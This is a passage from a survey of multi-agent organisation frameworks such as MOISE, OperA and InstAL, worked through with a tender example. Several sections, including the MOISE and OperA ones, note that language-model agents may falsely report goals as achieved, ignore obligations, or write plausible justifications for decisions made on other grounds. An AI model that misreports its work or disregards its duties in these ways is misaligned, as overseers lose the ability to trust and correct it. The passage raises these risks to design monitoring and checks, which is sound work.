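| The award is late | An unfulfilled obligation and a failure signal |
| The evaluator reports an award that it never published | Acceptance |

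The 2009 version let agents drop a mission halfway, and Boissier and Hübner wanted to use sanctions against those who did. Designers can still replace most of the software's refusals by writing a norm for that kind of violation. The software then lets the violation happen and obliges somebody to deal with it. In the paper-writing example, an agent can take two incompatible roles, but the editor then has 30 minutes to commit to the sanctioning mission.

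For a late award there is nothing the software can undo, so the failure amounts to an alarm.

The most serious weakness, in the last row of the table, is that a goal counts as achieved when a committed agent reports it. In the tutorial, for example, agents print lines such as "Writing title!", report each goal as satisfied and finish the scheme without having written a word. This is harmless in a demonstration, but it would need a remedy with language models, which may sincerely report that they have sent something when they have not.

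### JaCaMo: agents, environment and organisation together

JaCaMo is named after the three systems it combines. Jason runs the agents, CArtAgO provides the environment and MOISE provides the organisation. JaCaMo's website lists a 2020 book from MIT Press and several tutorials from 2023, so the platform has lasted longer than many research prototypes.

Jason agents are BDI agents, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans they are committed to). A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, the evaluator might have a plan that is triggered by the goal `publishAward` and applies if the agent believes there are valid bids. Its actions would be to open the bids, pick the cheapest and post the result.

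CArtAgO supplies the artifacts. An agent that "focuses" on an artifact receives its observable properties as beliefs, and the artifact's operations become actions the agent can take. MOISE's boards are CArtAgO artifacts, so an agent deals with the organisation in the same way as any other artifact.

The rules missing from the MOISE fragment belong in this environment. A programmer could write a bid box, an artifact with one operation for submitting a bid and another for opening all of them. The box would reject bids after the deadline and let only the evaluator open the rest. Boissier and Hübner note that designers can link organisational artifacts to the ones that control resources, so the bid box could look up the evaluator in the GroupBoard. MOISE would then only have to track the duties.

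An agent learns of its obligations in the same way. The Moise project's programming guide lists `obligation(agent, norm, goal, deadline)` among the beliefs that the boards produce. Agents also receive a signal when an obligation begins, is fulfilled or is breached. JaCaMo includes an optional library of plans for obedient agents, which adopt every goal they are obliged to achieve. In the guide's example, an agent called Carol has to commit to two missions. It accepts the one for writing sections and prints a message that it is ignoring the one for the bibliography.

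By default, the names must match exactly. If the organisation requires `publishAward` and the agent's plan is called `announceWinner`, nothing happens unless the programmer adds a translation.

A designer can rearrange the order of work without changing the agents' code, because the order is in the specification. Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, weighed this benefit against its drawbacks by programming the same team for the video game Bomberman twice, once in Jason alone and once with MOISE+. With MOISE+, Jensen had to think through the goals first, and the code for each goal was clear. But the code was wordy, with "empty" plans that only reported a goal complete once its subgoals were. The agents were also slower, since an explorer in the Jason-only team picked its next destination at once, while its counterpart waited for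 the organisation to announce the next goal. The comparison rests on one programmer's experience with the older central manager, so it is weak evidence about the speed of today's boards, but waiting is part of any design in which the organisation decides what comes next.

### What a language model would need

A language model could take the place of the Jason agent if an adapter connected it to the boards. The boards' operations, which are to adopt a role, commit to a mission, leave a mission and report a goal, convert easily into tools the model can call. As with ISLANDER's governors, the caller's identity must not come from the model, so the adapter would supply it. The adapter would also turn the boards' properties into text in the model's input, such as "You must achieve publishAward by Sunday noon. Bidding is closed."

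A model has an advantage over a Jason agent because it doesn't need a plan whose name matches the goal. MOISE lets the designer attach a plain description to each goal, and a model can work out what to do from a description such as "publish the winner and the price on the notice board".

Timing is harder. A Jason agent runs continuously and reacts when a belief changes. A language model runs only when a program sends it input, and with ordinary tool calls it receives only the answer to its last request. *An Event-Driven Software Architecture for Situated LLM Agents* (Tonelli, 2025) calls this "state blindness". An evaluator model that checked the board on Thursday would get no signal when bidding closed on Friday, and its two days would pass while it did nothing. It could check repeatedly, but every check takes time and costs money.

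Tonelli's solution borrows from artifacts by giving each tool a state that the agent can observe, events that signal changes, and a written manual. When the model has to wait, the software suspends that task and resumes it when the relevant event arrives, while other tasks continue. Tonelli tested the design in two simulations, a hydraulic pump that an agent had to operate in a safe order and a shared counter on which agents had to take turns, and it worked in both. The design is a proof of concept and keeps its data only in temporary memory. A MOISE board is a natural candidate for this design because it already emits signals.

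To catch false reports, the designer has to change the specification, for example by adding a goal `awardConfirmed` after `publishAward` and assigning it to a small conventional program that checks the notice board. The tender would then end only when an award was posted there. This works for anything a program can check, which does not include whether the evaluator compared the bids fairly.

The obligation still reaches the model as text, and the model may ignore it, as Carol did. Unlike with a prompt-only rule, the board records the breach where the other agents can see it. Some later systems keep a BDI agent in the role and use the language model inside it, so conventional code handles the obligations.

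### MOISE+MARL: roles as part of training

In the approaches described so far, an agent reads its duties and decides what to do about them. Designers can instead build the duties into the agent's training. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called MOISE+MARL. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at the same time.

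The framework converts MOISE's concepts into changes to the training:

- A role becomes a list of permitted actions for each situation, given what the agent has seen and done so far. A "hardness" between 0 and 1 sets how strictly the list applies. At 1, the agent can choose only from the list. At 0.7, the restriction applies at about 70% of steps.
- A role can also carry a penalty, which the software subtracts from the reward when the agent acts outside the list.
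- A goal becomes a bonus for reaching a certain sequence of observations and actions.
- An obligation makes the bonus larger than a permission does. The software multiplies the bonus by 1/(1 − *p* + ε), where *p* is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number. If ε were 0.1, an obligation would multiply the bonus by 10 and a permission by about 0.9.

Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulated environments. Predators chased prey, cooks prepared and served meals in the game Overcooked, robots moved goods in a warehouse, and defenders protected a network from cyberattacks. In each environment, they first trained agents without an organisation, using several learning algorithms, then retrained them with roles and missions, using the algorithm that had produced the most reward. The table gives the results without and with the organisation, at hardness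 1.

| Environment | Total reward | Rule violations | Organisational fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 200.1 → 245.8 | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 |
| Overcooked | 348.2 → 391.2 | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| Warehouse | 257.4 → 307.1 | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| Cyber-defence | 162.4 → 188.9 | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 |

Rewards rose by 12% to 23%. The zeros in the violations column are less impressive, because at hardness 1 the software removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. They are evidence that regimentation works, but not that the agents learned to respect a rule they could have broken.

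Organisational fit measures how far the agents behave as if they had roles and goals. An analysis method called TEMM uses recordings of the trained agents to group those that share long sequences of behaviour, and treats each group as an implicit role. It infers implicit goals from situations that successful agents have in common. The fit is high when the agents' behaviour stays close to these patterns. Since TEMM derives the patterns from that same behaviour, a high fit means that the agents act regularly, possibly in roles nobody intended. A separate consistency score, which compares the inferred organisation with the designer's, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. TEMM needs manual tuning, and a person has to remove spurious roles.

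Soulé and colleagues also trained agents with roles but no goals in three of the environments. In Overcooked these agents earned 348.9, almost the same as the 348.2 earned without any organisation. They earned 208.4 in the predator game and 278.6 in the warehouse, and in both cases their gain over agents without an organisation was less than half that of the full framework. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the goals, through which a designer who knew the task rewarded useful intermediate steps. Soulé and colleagues do not state whether the reward totals include the goal bonuses. If they do, the bonuses themselves account for part of the gain.

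The specifications also covered every situation the agents could meet, which Soulé and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. They expect the framework to struggle where roles change or are hard to define in advance.

None of the trained agents was a language model, and Soulé and colleagues mention language models only as a future aid for writing specifications. The restriction on actions would carry over most easily because it needs no training. The adapter can offer a model only the tools that its role permits at that moment, so an evaluator has no "publish award" tool until bidding closes. This restricts tool calls but not free text, in which a model can still promise a rival bidder anything. Only developers who can train the model can use the bonuses and penalties, and a firm that rents a model usually cannot train it to the same degree. The rise in reward is weaker evidence still,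 because these agents began with no knowledge of their tasks, whereas a language model already has some idea of what an evaluator does. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether fixed roles help them.

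## OperA: roles taken up by contract, with landmarks in place of scripts

OperA, an organisational language from Utrecht University, regulates interaction less closely than ISLANDER, which regulates every message, and more closely than MOISE, which leaves conversation between agents unregulated. It describes each interaction only by the results that the participants have to reach along the way. It also lets an agent negotiate the terms on which it takes a role. Dignum's doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), sets out the full language.

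One of OperA's first uses was for a large Dutch insurer that wanted its non-life insurance experts, who worked in different business units, to share what they knew. The insurer built a shared repository, but a survey about a year later found that hardly anyone used it. *An agent-mediated approach to the support of knowledge sharing in organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) reports that the experts preferred to share within a trusted group, on terms they agreed case by case. For example, one might hand over a market survey in return for a copy of the report that used it. The designers therefore planned to extend the repository with a "knowledge market" of personal agents. Because such deals can't be scripted in advance, the market needed a specification that left part of each interaction open.

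### Three layers, starting with the roles

The first layer, the organisational model, sets out the roles, interactions, norms and shared vocabulary that the system's owners want. The second, the social model, records which agents hold which roles and on what terms. The third, the interaction model, records how those agents have agreed to carry out a particular interaction.

Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2005), combined OperA with a framework for heavily regulated organisations and named the result OMNI. The role tables in OMNI have a fixed set of entries. For the tender's evaluator, they could look like this:

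| Entry | Evaluator |
|---|---|
| Objective | Outcome published |
| Sub-objectives | Bids read; bids compared |
| Rights | Open the sealed bids after the deadline |
| Norms | Must publish the outcome within two days of the deadline; must decline the job if it has ties to a bidder |
| Type | External |

"External" means that outside agents can apply for the role, which they cannot do for ISLANDER's internal roles. The norm about ties to a bidder is modelled on one in OMNI's main example, a scientific conference, where a reviewer must refuse to review a paper by a direct colleague.

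Designers break large objectives into smaller ones and assign them to different roles, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues advise them to stop while an agent still has several ways to reach its objective. If they divide objectives further, the agent becomes an ordinary program that follows a procedure and cannot react to changing circumstances.

### How one role gets another to do something

The buyer cannot produce a fair outcome alone, so its role depends on the evaluator's. OperA records such dependencies and offers three templates for how an objective passes from one role to another.

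| | Hierarchy | Market | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the objective passes | Delegation | Bidding | Request |
| Hiring the evaluator | The buyer instructs an in-house evaluator | Evaluators compete for the job | The buyer asks an evaluator, or an evaluator approaches the buyer |
| Typical staff roles | Controller | Matchmaker, reputation service, market master | Matchmaker, gatekeeper, notary, monitor |
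| Disputes | A supervisor decides | Haggling, then the courts | Reciprocity and reputation |

The choice of template follows the economist Oliver Williamson's argument about transaction costs. Uncertainty, specialised investments and the risk of opportunism make dealing with outsiders expensive, so they favour a hierarchy. Simple one-off exchanges favour a market. Networks suit parties that have their own interests but need one another repeatedly, like the insurer's experts.

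Real organisations mix the templates. In CARREL, a design for allocating human organs and tissues in Spain, hospitals cooperate as a network, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues added a hierarchy because the law requires an authority to monitor them. The tender is also a mixture, since suppliers compete in a market even if the buyer appoints the evaluator.

### Landmarks: what must be true along the way

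A landmark is a state that a scene must pass through, defined by statements that are true in that state. Dignum and colleagues credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Smith and others on conversations between agents. Typical landmarks are "an offer has been made" and "an offer has been accepted". Different sequences of messages can lead to the same state, so a few landmarks represent a family of protocols.

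The tender fits into one scene. This version simplifies OperA's notation:

```text
Scene      Tender
Roles      buyer (1), bidder (2..20), evaluator (1)
Result     outcome_published
Landmarks  L1  call_published(Deadline)
           L2  passed(Deadline) and has(evaluator, all_valid_bids)
           L3  outcome_published
Order      L1 BEFORE L2, L2 BEFORE L3, L3 BEFORE Deadline + 2 days
Norms      a bid is valid only if submitted BEFORE Deadline
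           bidder is FORBIDDEN to read another bidder's bid
           buyer is OBLIGED to send every answer to all bidders
```

The scene leaves open how the bids reach the evaluator. Bidders could send them to a clerk, put them in a locked store, or email encrypted files and release the keys on Friday at noon. A bidder could also ask whether the price should include delivery. In ISLANDER, each of these would need its own arcs. An "outcome" can be an award or an announcement that nobody won, so a tender without bids can finish, unlike in the ISLANDER and MOISE versions.

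The landmarks alone would also accept a tender in which every firm emailed its price to all its rivals. ISLANDER kept the bids sealed because no arc let one bidder see another's. In OperA, the designer has to anticipate this and ban it explicitly. OperA's designers therefore risk allowing harmful actions they didn't think of, whereas the risk in ISLANDER is forbidding harmless ones.

Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2002) point out in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* that each landmark a designer adds leaves the agents less to decide. A landmark after every message would in effect bring back a fixed protocol.

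### A contract for taking a role

An agent that takes a role makes a social contract with the society, much as an employee does with a company. In the knowledge market, a gatekeeper agent negotiates on the society's behalf. In the simplest contract, the agent accepts the role exactly as written. In the conference example, the agent Anne reviews papers on the standard terms, while Bob negotiates a maximum of three papers instead of five.

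A consultancy's agent might take the evaluator role on these terms:

```text
Agent      EvalCo-1
Role       evaluator
Period     from call_published until outcome_published
Price      1,000 euros, due on publication
Clauses    OBLIGED to give a written reason for each rejected bid
           PERMITTED to consult one outside cost expert
Sanction   late outcome: loses half the fee
```

A contract can also change the role's own rules. In CARREL, a hospital normally must report a transplant's result after one day, and again after three months and a year. One hospital's contract moves the first report to three days and the second to two months. In the tender, if EvalCo-1 negotiated four days for its decision, bidders who had read the two-day rule would be relying on a limit that no longer applied. The buyer should make that limit non-negotiable, or at least publish the change.

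The contract leaves open how an agent weighs the role's objectives against its own goals. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe a range of agents, from those that set their own goals aside while they hold the role to those that ignore the role's objectives. The society can observe only the agents' behaviour, and can respond only with norms and sanctions.

### An agreement for carrying out a scene

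The interaction contract specifies which agents take part in a scene, the protocol they will follow and any extra conditions. In the tender, the participants might agree to upload bids to a locked store, ask questions by Wednesday and receive the answers on Thursday.

Dignum and colleagues give an example from the insurer's market. Anne agrees to send Bob a report on competitors' prices, and in return Bob agrees to comment on it and later share a new pricing concept for car insurance. A notary agent registers the deal and appoints a monitor, which can remind both sides of approaching deadlines. If one of them defaults and the contract names no sanction, the market's general norm applies, and the defaulter gets lower priority in later exchanges.

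The deadlines in a contract can depend on one another. In the 2002 paper by Dignum and colleagues, a seller has two days to deliver a bicycle, and the buyer then has one day to pay 500 euros. The scene requires only that the buyer pays, and the two agents added the timetable.

### One deadline, written out in logic

OperA's contracts use a formal language, the Logic for Contract Representation, which treats each moment as having several possible futures, including some in which an agent breaks its commitments. An obligation therefore marks futures without the required outcome as violations, but does not guarantee that outcome.

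Let *D* be the end of the evaluator's two days. The duty to publish, and the rule that Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues would derive from it, are:

`O_evaluator( publish(outcome) < D )`
`not done(publish(outcome)) → [pass(D)] V`

The first line means that the evaluator ought to publish before *D*. In the second, the square brackets mean "after this event", and *V* is a violation. If the evaluator has not published, *V* holds as soon as *D* passes. For example, if bidding closes on Friday at noon, *D* is Sunday at noon. If the evaluator publishes on Saturday, the condition on the left is false and no violation occurs when *D* passes. If it has not published by Sunday noon, the violation exists from that moment, even if it publishes on Monday.

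Jan Broersen, also at Utrecht, argues that duties to achieve something generally need a deadline. Without one, an evaluator that had not published anything could always say it still intended to.

The designer then specifies the condition that triggers *V*, a sanction, the repairs, and the roles responsible for detecting it. When a conference reviewer misses a deadline, the sanction is removal from the committee, and the repair is to find a replacement and set a new date. The same approach could apply to a late evaluator in the tender. This is more useful than the alarm in MOISE because the specification includes a way to get the award published after all. But an agent must still notice the violation and carry out the repair.

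### More freedom for the agent, more work for the monitor

An agent that receives only landmarks has to plan its own route between them and check that the plan breaks no norm. In 2005 this took a far more complex agent than following a script did. A language model can make such plans from a plain description. If it is told to publish an outcome by Sunday noon with a reason for each rejected bid, it can read bids in different formats, ask a supplier to clarify a unit price and draft the notice, without having to fit every message to a template. Landmarks therefore seem to suit language models better than ISLANDER's scripts do, though a model that plans well may still misjudge whether its plan is allowed.

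Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest giving agents both a ready-made protocol and the rules behind it. A simple agent follows the protocol, while one that understands the rules can depart from it when something goes wrong. Suppose the tender's protocol has the evaluator check references before prices, but the reference service is down. If no rule requires that order, the evaluator can start with the prices. ISLANDER would block this step even though it breaks no norm.

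Monitoring is harder in OperA than in AMELI. AMELI mechanically compares a message with a template, while a monitor in OperA has to decide whether a state holds. A program can easily confirm that a notice is on the board. To confirm that all bidders received the same answers, somebody has to read the correspondence and judge whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. A second language model could do this, but its misreadings would enter the official record.

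Some norms concern things that no monitor can observe. A conference may require reviewers to judge papers only on quality, but nobody can see why a reviewer rejected one. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend requiring something visible instead, such as objective reasons for each decision. This is why the evaluator's contract above requires written reasons. Such reasons are weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can write a plausible justification for a choice it made on other grounds.

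In one of OMNI's sample contracts, the formal clause *permits* the conference chair to accept papers whose reviews are late, but the explanation in the text says the chair is *obliged* to accept them. A conventional program would run the formula, while a language model given both versions would have to guess which one was binding.

### What the tools could check

Dignum and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that OperA produced a conceptual model, not a running system. Designers could not directly verify, for example, that a society would keep making progress. Their prototype of the knowledge market connected two agents through a matchmaker and used points to pay for knowledge, but it left out the negotiated exchanges that had motivated the design.

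In 2005, the software for negotiating protocols automatically and for checking an agreed protocol against a scene's landmarks was also still unfinished. For CARREL, the designers used the landmarks as a guide and drew the final protocol themselves in ISLANDER, so the hospitals' agents received a fixed script.

Okouya and Dignum (2008) presented OperettA, a prototype editor for the organisational model. Aldewereld and Dignum (2011) described it as a development environment. The 2008 prototype rejected duplicate names, arguments of the wrong type and scenes joined without a transition. If two roles worked together in a scene but had no dependency between them, it advised the designer to add one. It could also find some conflicts between goals and norms, such as when a role had to buy food but was forbidden to spend money.

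For the tender, the prototype could warn about an evaluator that had to publish the outcome but was forbidden to name the winner. Its checks did not yet cover violations, so it could not determine what would follow if the evaluator published nothing by Sunday noon.

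## InstAL: computing duties and breaches from a record of events

InstAL, the Institutional Action Language from the University of Bath, computes the consequences of a breach, which the OperettA prototype could not. The designer writes rules for how each event changes the participants' rights and duties. Software then applies these rules to a sequence of events and computes, after each event, what each participant may do, what each must do and who has committed a breach.

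InstAL has no built-in scenes, groups or roles. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, advise designers to start by listing the actors, events and facts that the institution needs to record. Designers represent roles as facts, such as `roleOf(alice, bidder)`. This keeps the language small, but Padget and colleagues concede that it is cumbersome to adjust an agent's rights whenever it takes or leaves a role.

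### Three kinds of event and a store of facts

An observable event, such as a message arriving or a timer going off, happens outside the institution. An institutional event is what the observable event counts as. *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, by Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, gives the example of shooting somebody as an observable event and murder as an institutional one. A violation event marks a breach.

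The institutional state consists of fluents, facts that are true while they are in the state and false when they are absent. Most fluents persist until a rule ends them. Designers define their own, such as `bidSubmitted`, and three others have a fixed meaning:

- `pow(e)`: the institutional event *e* can take effect.
- `perm(e)`: the event *e* can happen without a violation.
- `obl(e, d, v)`: the event *e* must happen before the event *d*, otherwise the violation *v* occurs.

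A few fluents don't persist and are true only while a condition holds. The tender example in InstAL's *Guide* uses one to mark any agent that is both a bidder and an evaluator. ISLANDER would prevent the agent from taking the second role, while InstAL only records that it holds both.

### Power and permission

InstAL makes the difference between power and permission exact. An institutional event without power does not occur, so it changes nothing. An event without permission triggers a violation, whether or not it has any effect. For a bid, the combinations are:

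| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| With power | The bid counts | The bid counts, and the bidder has committed a breach |
| Without power | The bid does not count | The bid does not count, and the bidder has committed a breach |

The designer can therefore decide what happens to late bids. If the deadline ends only the permission, a late bid still counts, but the institution can penalise it. If the deadline also ends the power, the bid is void and can still be penalised. The message can arrive in either case, because InstAL, unlike AMELI, doesn't mediate the agents' messages.

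InstAL prohibits any declared event that lacks permission, so the designer does not need a separate rule against reading rival bids. The designer declares an event for reading a bid and permits it only for the evaluator, and only after the deadline. InstAL ignores events that the designer never declared. For example, if a bidder asks whether the price should include delivery and no such event was declared, InstAL neither refuses nor records the question, whereas ISLANDER would refuse it.

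### The two kinds of rule

A generation rule determines which events count as which institutional events, and a consequence rule determines which fluents an event starts or ends. These rules are from the guide's tender, with shorter variable names. *A* is an agent, *B* a bid and *T* a tender.

```text
submitBid(A, B, T) generates intSubmitBid(A, B, T)
    if roleOf(A, bidder);

intRegisterBid(A, B, T) initiates
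    perm(submitBid(A, B, T)), perm(intSubmitBid(A, B, T)),
    pow(intSubmitBid(A, B, T)),
    obl(submitBid(A, B, T), intSubmissionDue(T),
        lateSubmission(A, B, T));

intSubmitBid(A, B, T) initiates bidSubmitted(T, B, A);

intSubmissionDue(T) terminates
    perm(submitBid(A, B, T)), perm(intSubmitBid(A, B, T)),
    pow(intSubmitBid(A, B, T));
```

The prefix `int` marks an institutional event. In this version of the tender, registering a bid gives a supplier the power, permission and duty to submit it.

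The software processes each observable event in four steps:

1. It applies the generation rules to the event, and then to the events they produce, until nothing new appears.
2. It adds a violation for every event that lacked permission and for every open duty whose deadline event has just occurred.
3. It applies the consequence rules to all these events and collects the fluents to start and the fluents to end. A duty ends as soon as its event or its deadline occurs.
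4. It computes the next state as (old state − ended fluents) ∪ started fluents.

All the events in one round count as simultaneous, and every condition is checked against the state before that round. If the rules both start and end the same fluent, it holds in the next state, because additions are applied after removals.

### A late bid, event by event

Suppose the buyer has published the call, and Alice and Bob have registered the bids b1 and b3. Alice submits on time and Bob submits after the deadline. Applying the guide's rules gives this history:

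| Observable event | What follows from it | Institutional state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | No bids received. Alice and Bob each have the power, the permission and a duty to submit. |
| Alice submits b1 | `intSubmitBid` for b1 | One bid received. Alice's duty has ended and Bob's is open. A receipt for b1 is due. |
| A receipt for b1 goes out | `intNotifyReceipt` for b1 | One bid received. Only Bob's duty is open. |
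| The deadline passes | `intSubmissionDue`; the violation `lateSubmission` for Bob | One bid received. Nobody has the power or permission to submit. No duties are open. |
| Bob submits b3 | A violation for submitting without permission | No change. |

Bob commits two breaches. The first, `lateSubmission`, occurs at the deadline and would occur even if Bob never sent a bid. The second occurs when the late bid arrives. The bid doesn't count because the deadline ended Bob's power to submit it.

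Both violations are events, so they appear in the history but not in the state. To exclude Bob from future tenders, the designer would have to add a rule that turns a violation into a lasting fact, such as `lateSubmission(A, B, T) initiates barred(A)`, and make registration depend on that fact. A duty also disappears once somebody breaches it. If the evaluator missed its two-day deadline, it would no longer owe an award unless another rule created a new duty.

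The duty to send a receipt requires the event `notifyReceipt(alice, b1, T)` to occur. Alice is the bidder in this event, and the rule doesn't name who has to send the receipt. InstAL attaches duties to events, so a designer who wants to hold an agent responsible must include that agent in the event.

Deadlines are also events, because InstAL has no clock. Something outside it, such as a timer, must report that the deadline has passed. If the timer fails, InstAL cannot detect late bids. Padget and colleagues admit that this can frustrate designers at first, but think it helps because designers must identify the event that closes each period.

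### Possible histories as solutions of a logic program

InstAL translates a specification into answer set programming. In this form of logic programming, the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a program called a solver finds all the solutions. Potassco, the project behind the solver clingo, introduces it with this rule:

`innocent(Suspect) :- motive(Suspect), not guilty(Suspect).`

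The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not` means that nothing in the program establishes the statement that follows. A suspect with a motive is therefore innocent unless some rule or fact establishes that the suspect is guilty. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies all the rules and contains nothing the rules don't support.

The translation adds a moment in time to every statement. In simplified form, the generation rule for bids and the general rule for persistence become:

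```text
occurred(intSubmitBid(A, B, T), I) :-
    occurred(submitBid(A, B, T), I),
    holdsat(pow(intSubmitBid(A, B, T)), I),
    holdsat(roleOf(A, bidder), I).

holdsat(F, J) :-
    holdsat(F, I), not terminated(F, I), next(I, J).
```

Under the second rule, a fluent *F* that holds at moment *I* also holds at the next moment *J* unless something ends it. The Event Calculus, an older logic of events and their effects, treats persistence in much the same way.

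Another rule lets the solver choose any one observable event at each moment. Each answer set is then a possible history of the institution, with its events and all the resulting states. If the designer supplies the events, as in the table above, there is exactly one answer set. Otherwise the solver generates every history up to a length that the designer sets. The number of histories grows exponentially with this length. Ten possible events and five moments give 100,000 histories, so designers usually add constraints to keep only the interesting ones.

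### Checking a design for bad histories

InstAL began as a tool for checking designs. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, argued that institutions would be really useful only once designers could prove that certain properties hold in every possible encounter. ISLANDER's editor checks whether an agent can reach the scene where it has a duty. InstAL can also search for histories in which the agent reaches that scene but breaches the duty.

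The designer describes an undesirable history and asks the solver for examples. The guide's tender contains a fault that such a search would find. A bidder keeps the power to submit until the deadline, and no rule checks whether they have already submitted the bid. If Alice submits b1 twice, the counter reaches two and the tender has "sufficient bids", even though Alice is the only bidder. This history needs only four events (publishing the call, registering b1 and submitting it twice). Adding the condition `not bidSubmitted(T, B, A)` to the generation rule would fix the fault.

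Cliffe, De Vos and Padget's paper on multiple institutions gives an example about loans. A borrower must repay before leaving, and leaving without repaying is a violation. Their search for a loan that nobody ever repays returned one history, in which Bob borrows money and leaves. They then linked the loan to an enforcement institution that permits a fine after the violation and counts the fine as repayment. When they repeated the search, they found no history with an unpaid loan within the length they had set.

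This result depends on somebody imposing the fine, an observable event that InstAL cannot bring about. A clean search result also rules out only the histories that the designer described, and the diagram of the combined system shows a problem that the search did not cover. The enforcer must impose the fine before the contract ends, but the fine counts as repayment, which ends the contract at the same moment. InstAL registers a violation whenever a deadline occurs while the duty is still open, so the enforcer commits a violation even though it imposes the fine as required.

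### Monitoring a running system and informing the agents

The software can also apply the same specification to a live system. After each event, it computes one new state and sends any new duties to the agents. Padget and colleagues call this use a "social sensor" because it adds the institution's interpretation to what the agents can already perceive. Most of the applications they list are simulations, including one with computer-controlled characters in the virtual world Second Life and one with vehicles in traffic.

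InstAL can process only events expressed in its own vocabulary. If a language model writes that its firm "could probably do it for 40,000", something other than InstAL must first determine whether that message counts as a `submitBid` event.

In *Deontic Sensors*, Padget, De Vos and Page (2018) turned InstAL into a web service that any agent platform can call. The platform reports an action, and the service returns what is now permitted, prohibited or obligatory. In their demonstration, an agent called Alice wants to perform an action that two institutions initially prohibit. Alice gets a permit from one institution, learns that the other still prohibits the action, gets a second permit and goes ahead. They also tested the service under load across a wide-area network. The average time per query fell about twentyfold as the batch size grew from 2 to 250 queries, so most of the delay for small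 batches came from the network.

Agents can also ask about an action before they take it. Padget and colleagues call this use a "social oracle". Bob's agent could ask whether bid b3 would still count if submitted now, or which actions would lead to an accepted bid without a breach. The service works out the hypothetical history without changing the real one.

*Deontic Sensors* stresses that these institutions observe and do not enforce. A notice that an action is prohibited doesn't prevent it, and an agent that doesn't understand such notices can ignore them. A platform could use the notices to block prohibited actions, much as AMELI's governors do. Otherwise, a language model could disregard its duties, as it could with MOISE's boards.

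### Linking several institutions

Padget and colleagues divide the tender into four institutions, for publication, review, decision and notification. Designers can test each one separately before connecting them with a bridge, a further specification made of rules such as these:

```text
intSubmissionDue(T) xgenerates reviewStarts(T);
intSubmitBid(A, B, T) xinitiates bidInfo(T, B, A);
```

The first rule starts the review in the next institution when bidding closes in the publication institution. The second adds a record to the review institution when a valid bid is made. One outside event can therefore have effects across several institutions. In the example, the end of the decision period triggers an acceptance of Alice's bid and a rejection of Bob's in the notification institution.

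An institution also needs power to generate events in another institution. For example, the publication institution can start a review only if the designer has given it the power to generate that event in the review institution. Without that power, the rule has no effect, just as a bidder's announcement of a winner creates no award.

Linked institutions can contradict each other. Padget and colleagues call a conflict weak if a fact is true in one institution and false in another, and strong if one institution obliges an action that another doesn't permit. For example, a transparency institution might oblige the evaluator to publish every price while a confidentiality institution doesn't permit it. The solver can find the histories that lead to such a conflict, and related tools can propose revised rules.

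### Institutions that govern other institutions

A bridge connects institutions side by side. *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) extended InstAL so that one institution can regulate the duties another imposes. The higher institution governs the lower one, which governs the agents. European directives relate to national laws in a similar way.

Their example is a contract under which a person supplies photographs of storm damage. The client can ask for a photograph or for the person's location, and either request creates a duty to respond before leaving the area. The supplier has a policy that any contract must satisfy:

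- The contract may not impose a duty to supply a photograph until the supplier has accepted the request.
- The contract may not impose a duty to reveal the supplier's location while the supplier is in a sensitive area.

In the formal language, the second rule is a prohibition with an obligation inside it. Simplified, it is `pro(obl(provide_location, leave), leave)`. The inner part obliges the supplier to give the location before leaving, and the outer part prohibits the contract from imposing this duty until the supplier has left.

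King and colleagues ran a history of three events in which the client asks for a photograph, the supplier walks into a sensitive street without accepting, and the client asks for the supplier's location. The supplier breaches the contract by leaving without taking the photograph. The contract breaches the policy twice, because it imposes the duty to take the photograph too early and the duty to give a location in a forbidden place. The supplier's software could run this check before signing and reject the contract. A procurement authority could test whether a buyer's tender rules ever oblige a bidder to reveal its price before the deadline.

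This extension reverses one of InstAL's defaults. King and colleagues write prohibitions explicitly and permit everything else.

The original language also has no rules about changing the rules. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker) adds them by extending counts-as rules to changes in the law. For example, a vote counts as a change of the law if the voters make up the government. If the conditions aren't met, the law does not change. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) combines both extensions and separates how designers *should* write rules from when they *can* change them, applying the distinction between permission and power to the people who make the rules.

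Rule changes can also apply to the past. The framework then creates a new version of the institution and recomputes its history as if the new rule had been in force from the earlier date. A change can depend on the result. In one example, a government's change takes effect only if it doesn't make anyone a criminal for something they did before the change. A tender could have a similar safeguard. The buyer might decide after the deadline that every bid should have included references, but the change would fail if it turned Alice's valid bid into a breach.

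## Lamas and other ways to put a language model into a role

King's extensions of InstAL determine whether a change to the rules is valid, but somebody still has to propose the change. Lamas is a design for an organisation of language-model agents that would detect when its rules work badly and revise them while it runs. Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues published the architecture in *LAMAS* in August 2026. They argue that language-model agents usually fail when they have to organise themselves, and that popular toolkits such as LangGraph and CrewAI produce teams whose structure can't adapt. Their design takes positions, rights and duties from the older research and adds a procedure for changing them.

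### Two agents for every position

Lamas splits each job between a position agent, which holds the job's permissions, obligations and rules of interaction, and a member agent, which does the work. The member can be a language model, a person at a screen or an ordinary program. Dellen and colleagues compare the position to an interface in programming, which states what a component must offer, and the member to the code behind it. Members can join and leave, but positions stay the same until the organisational model changes.

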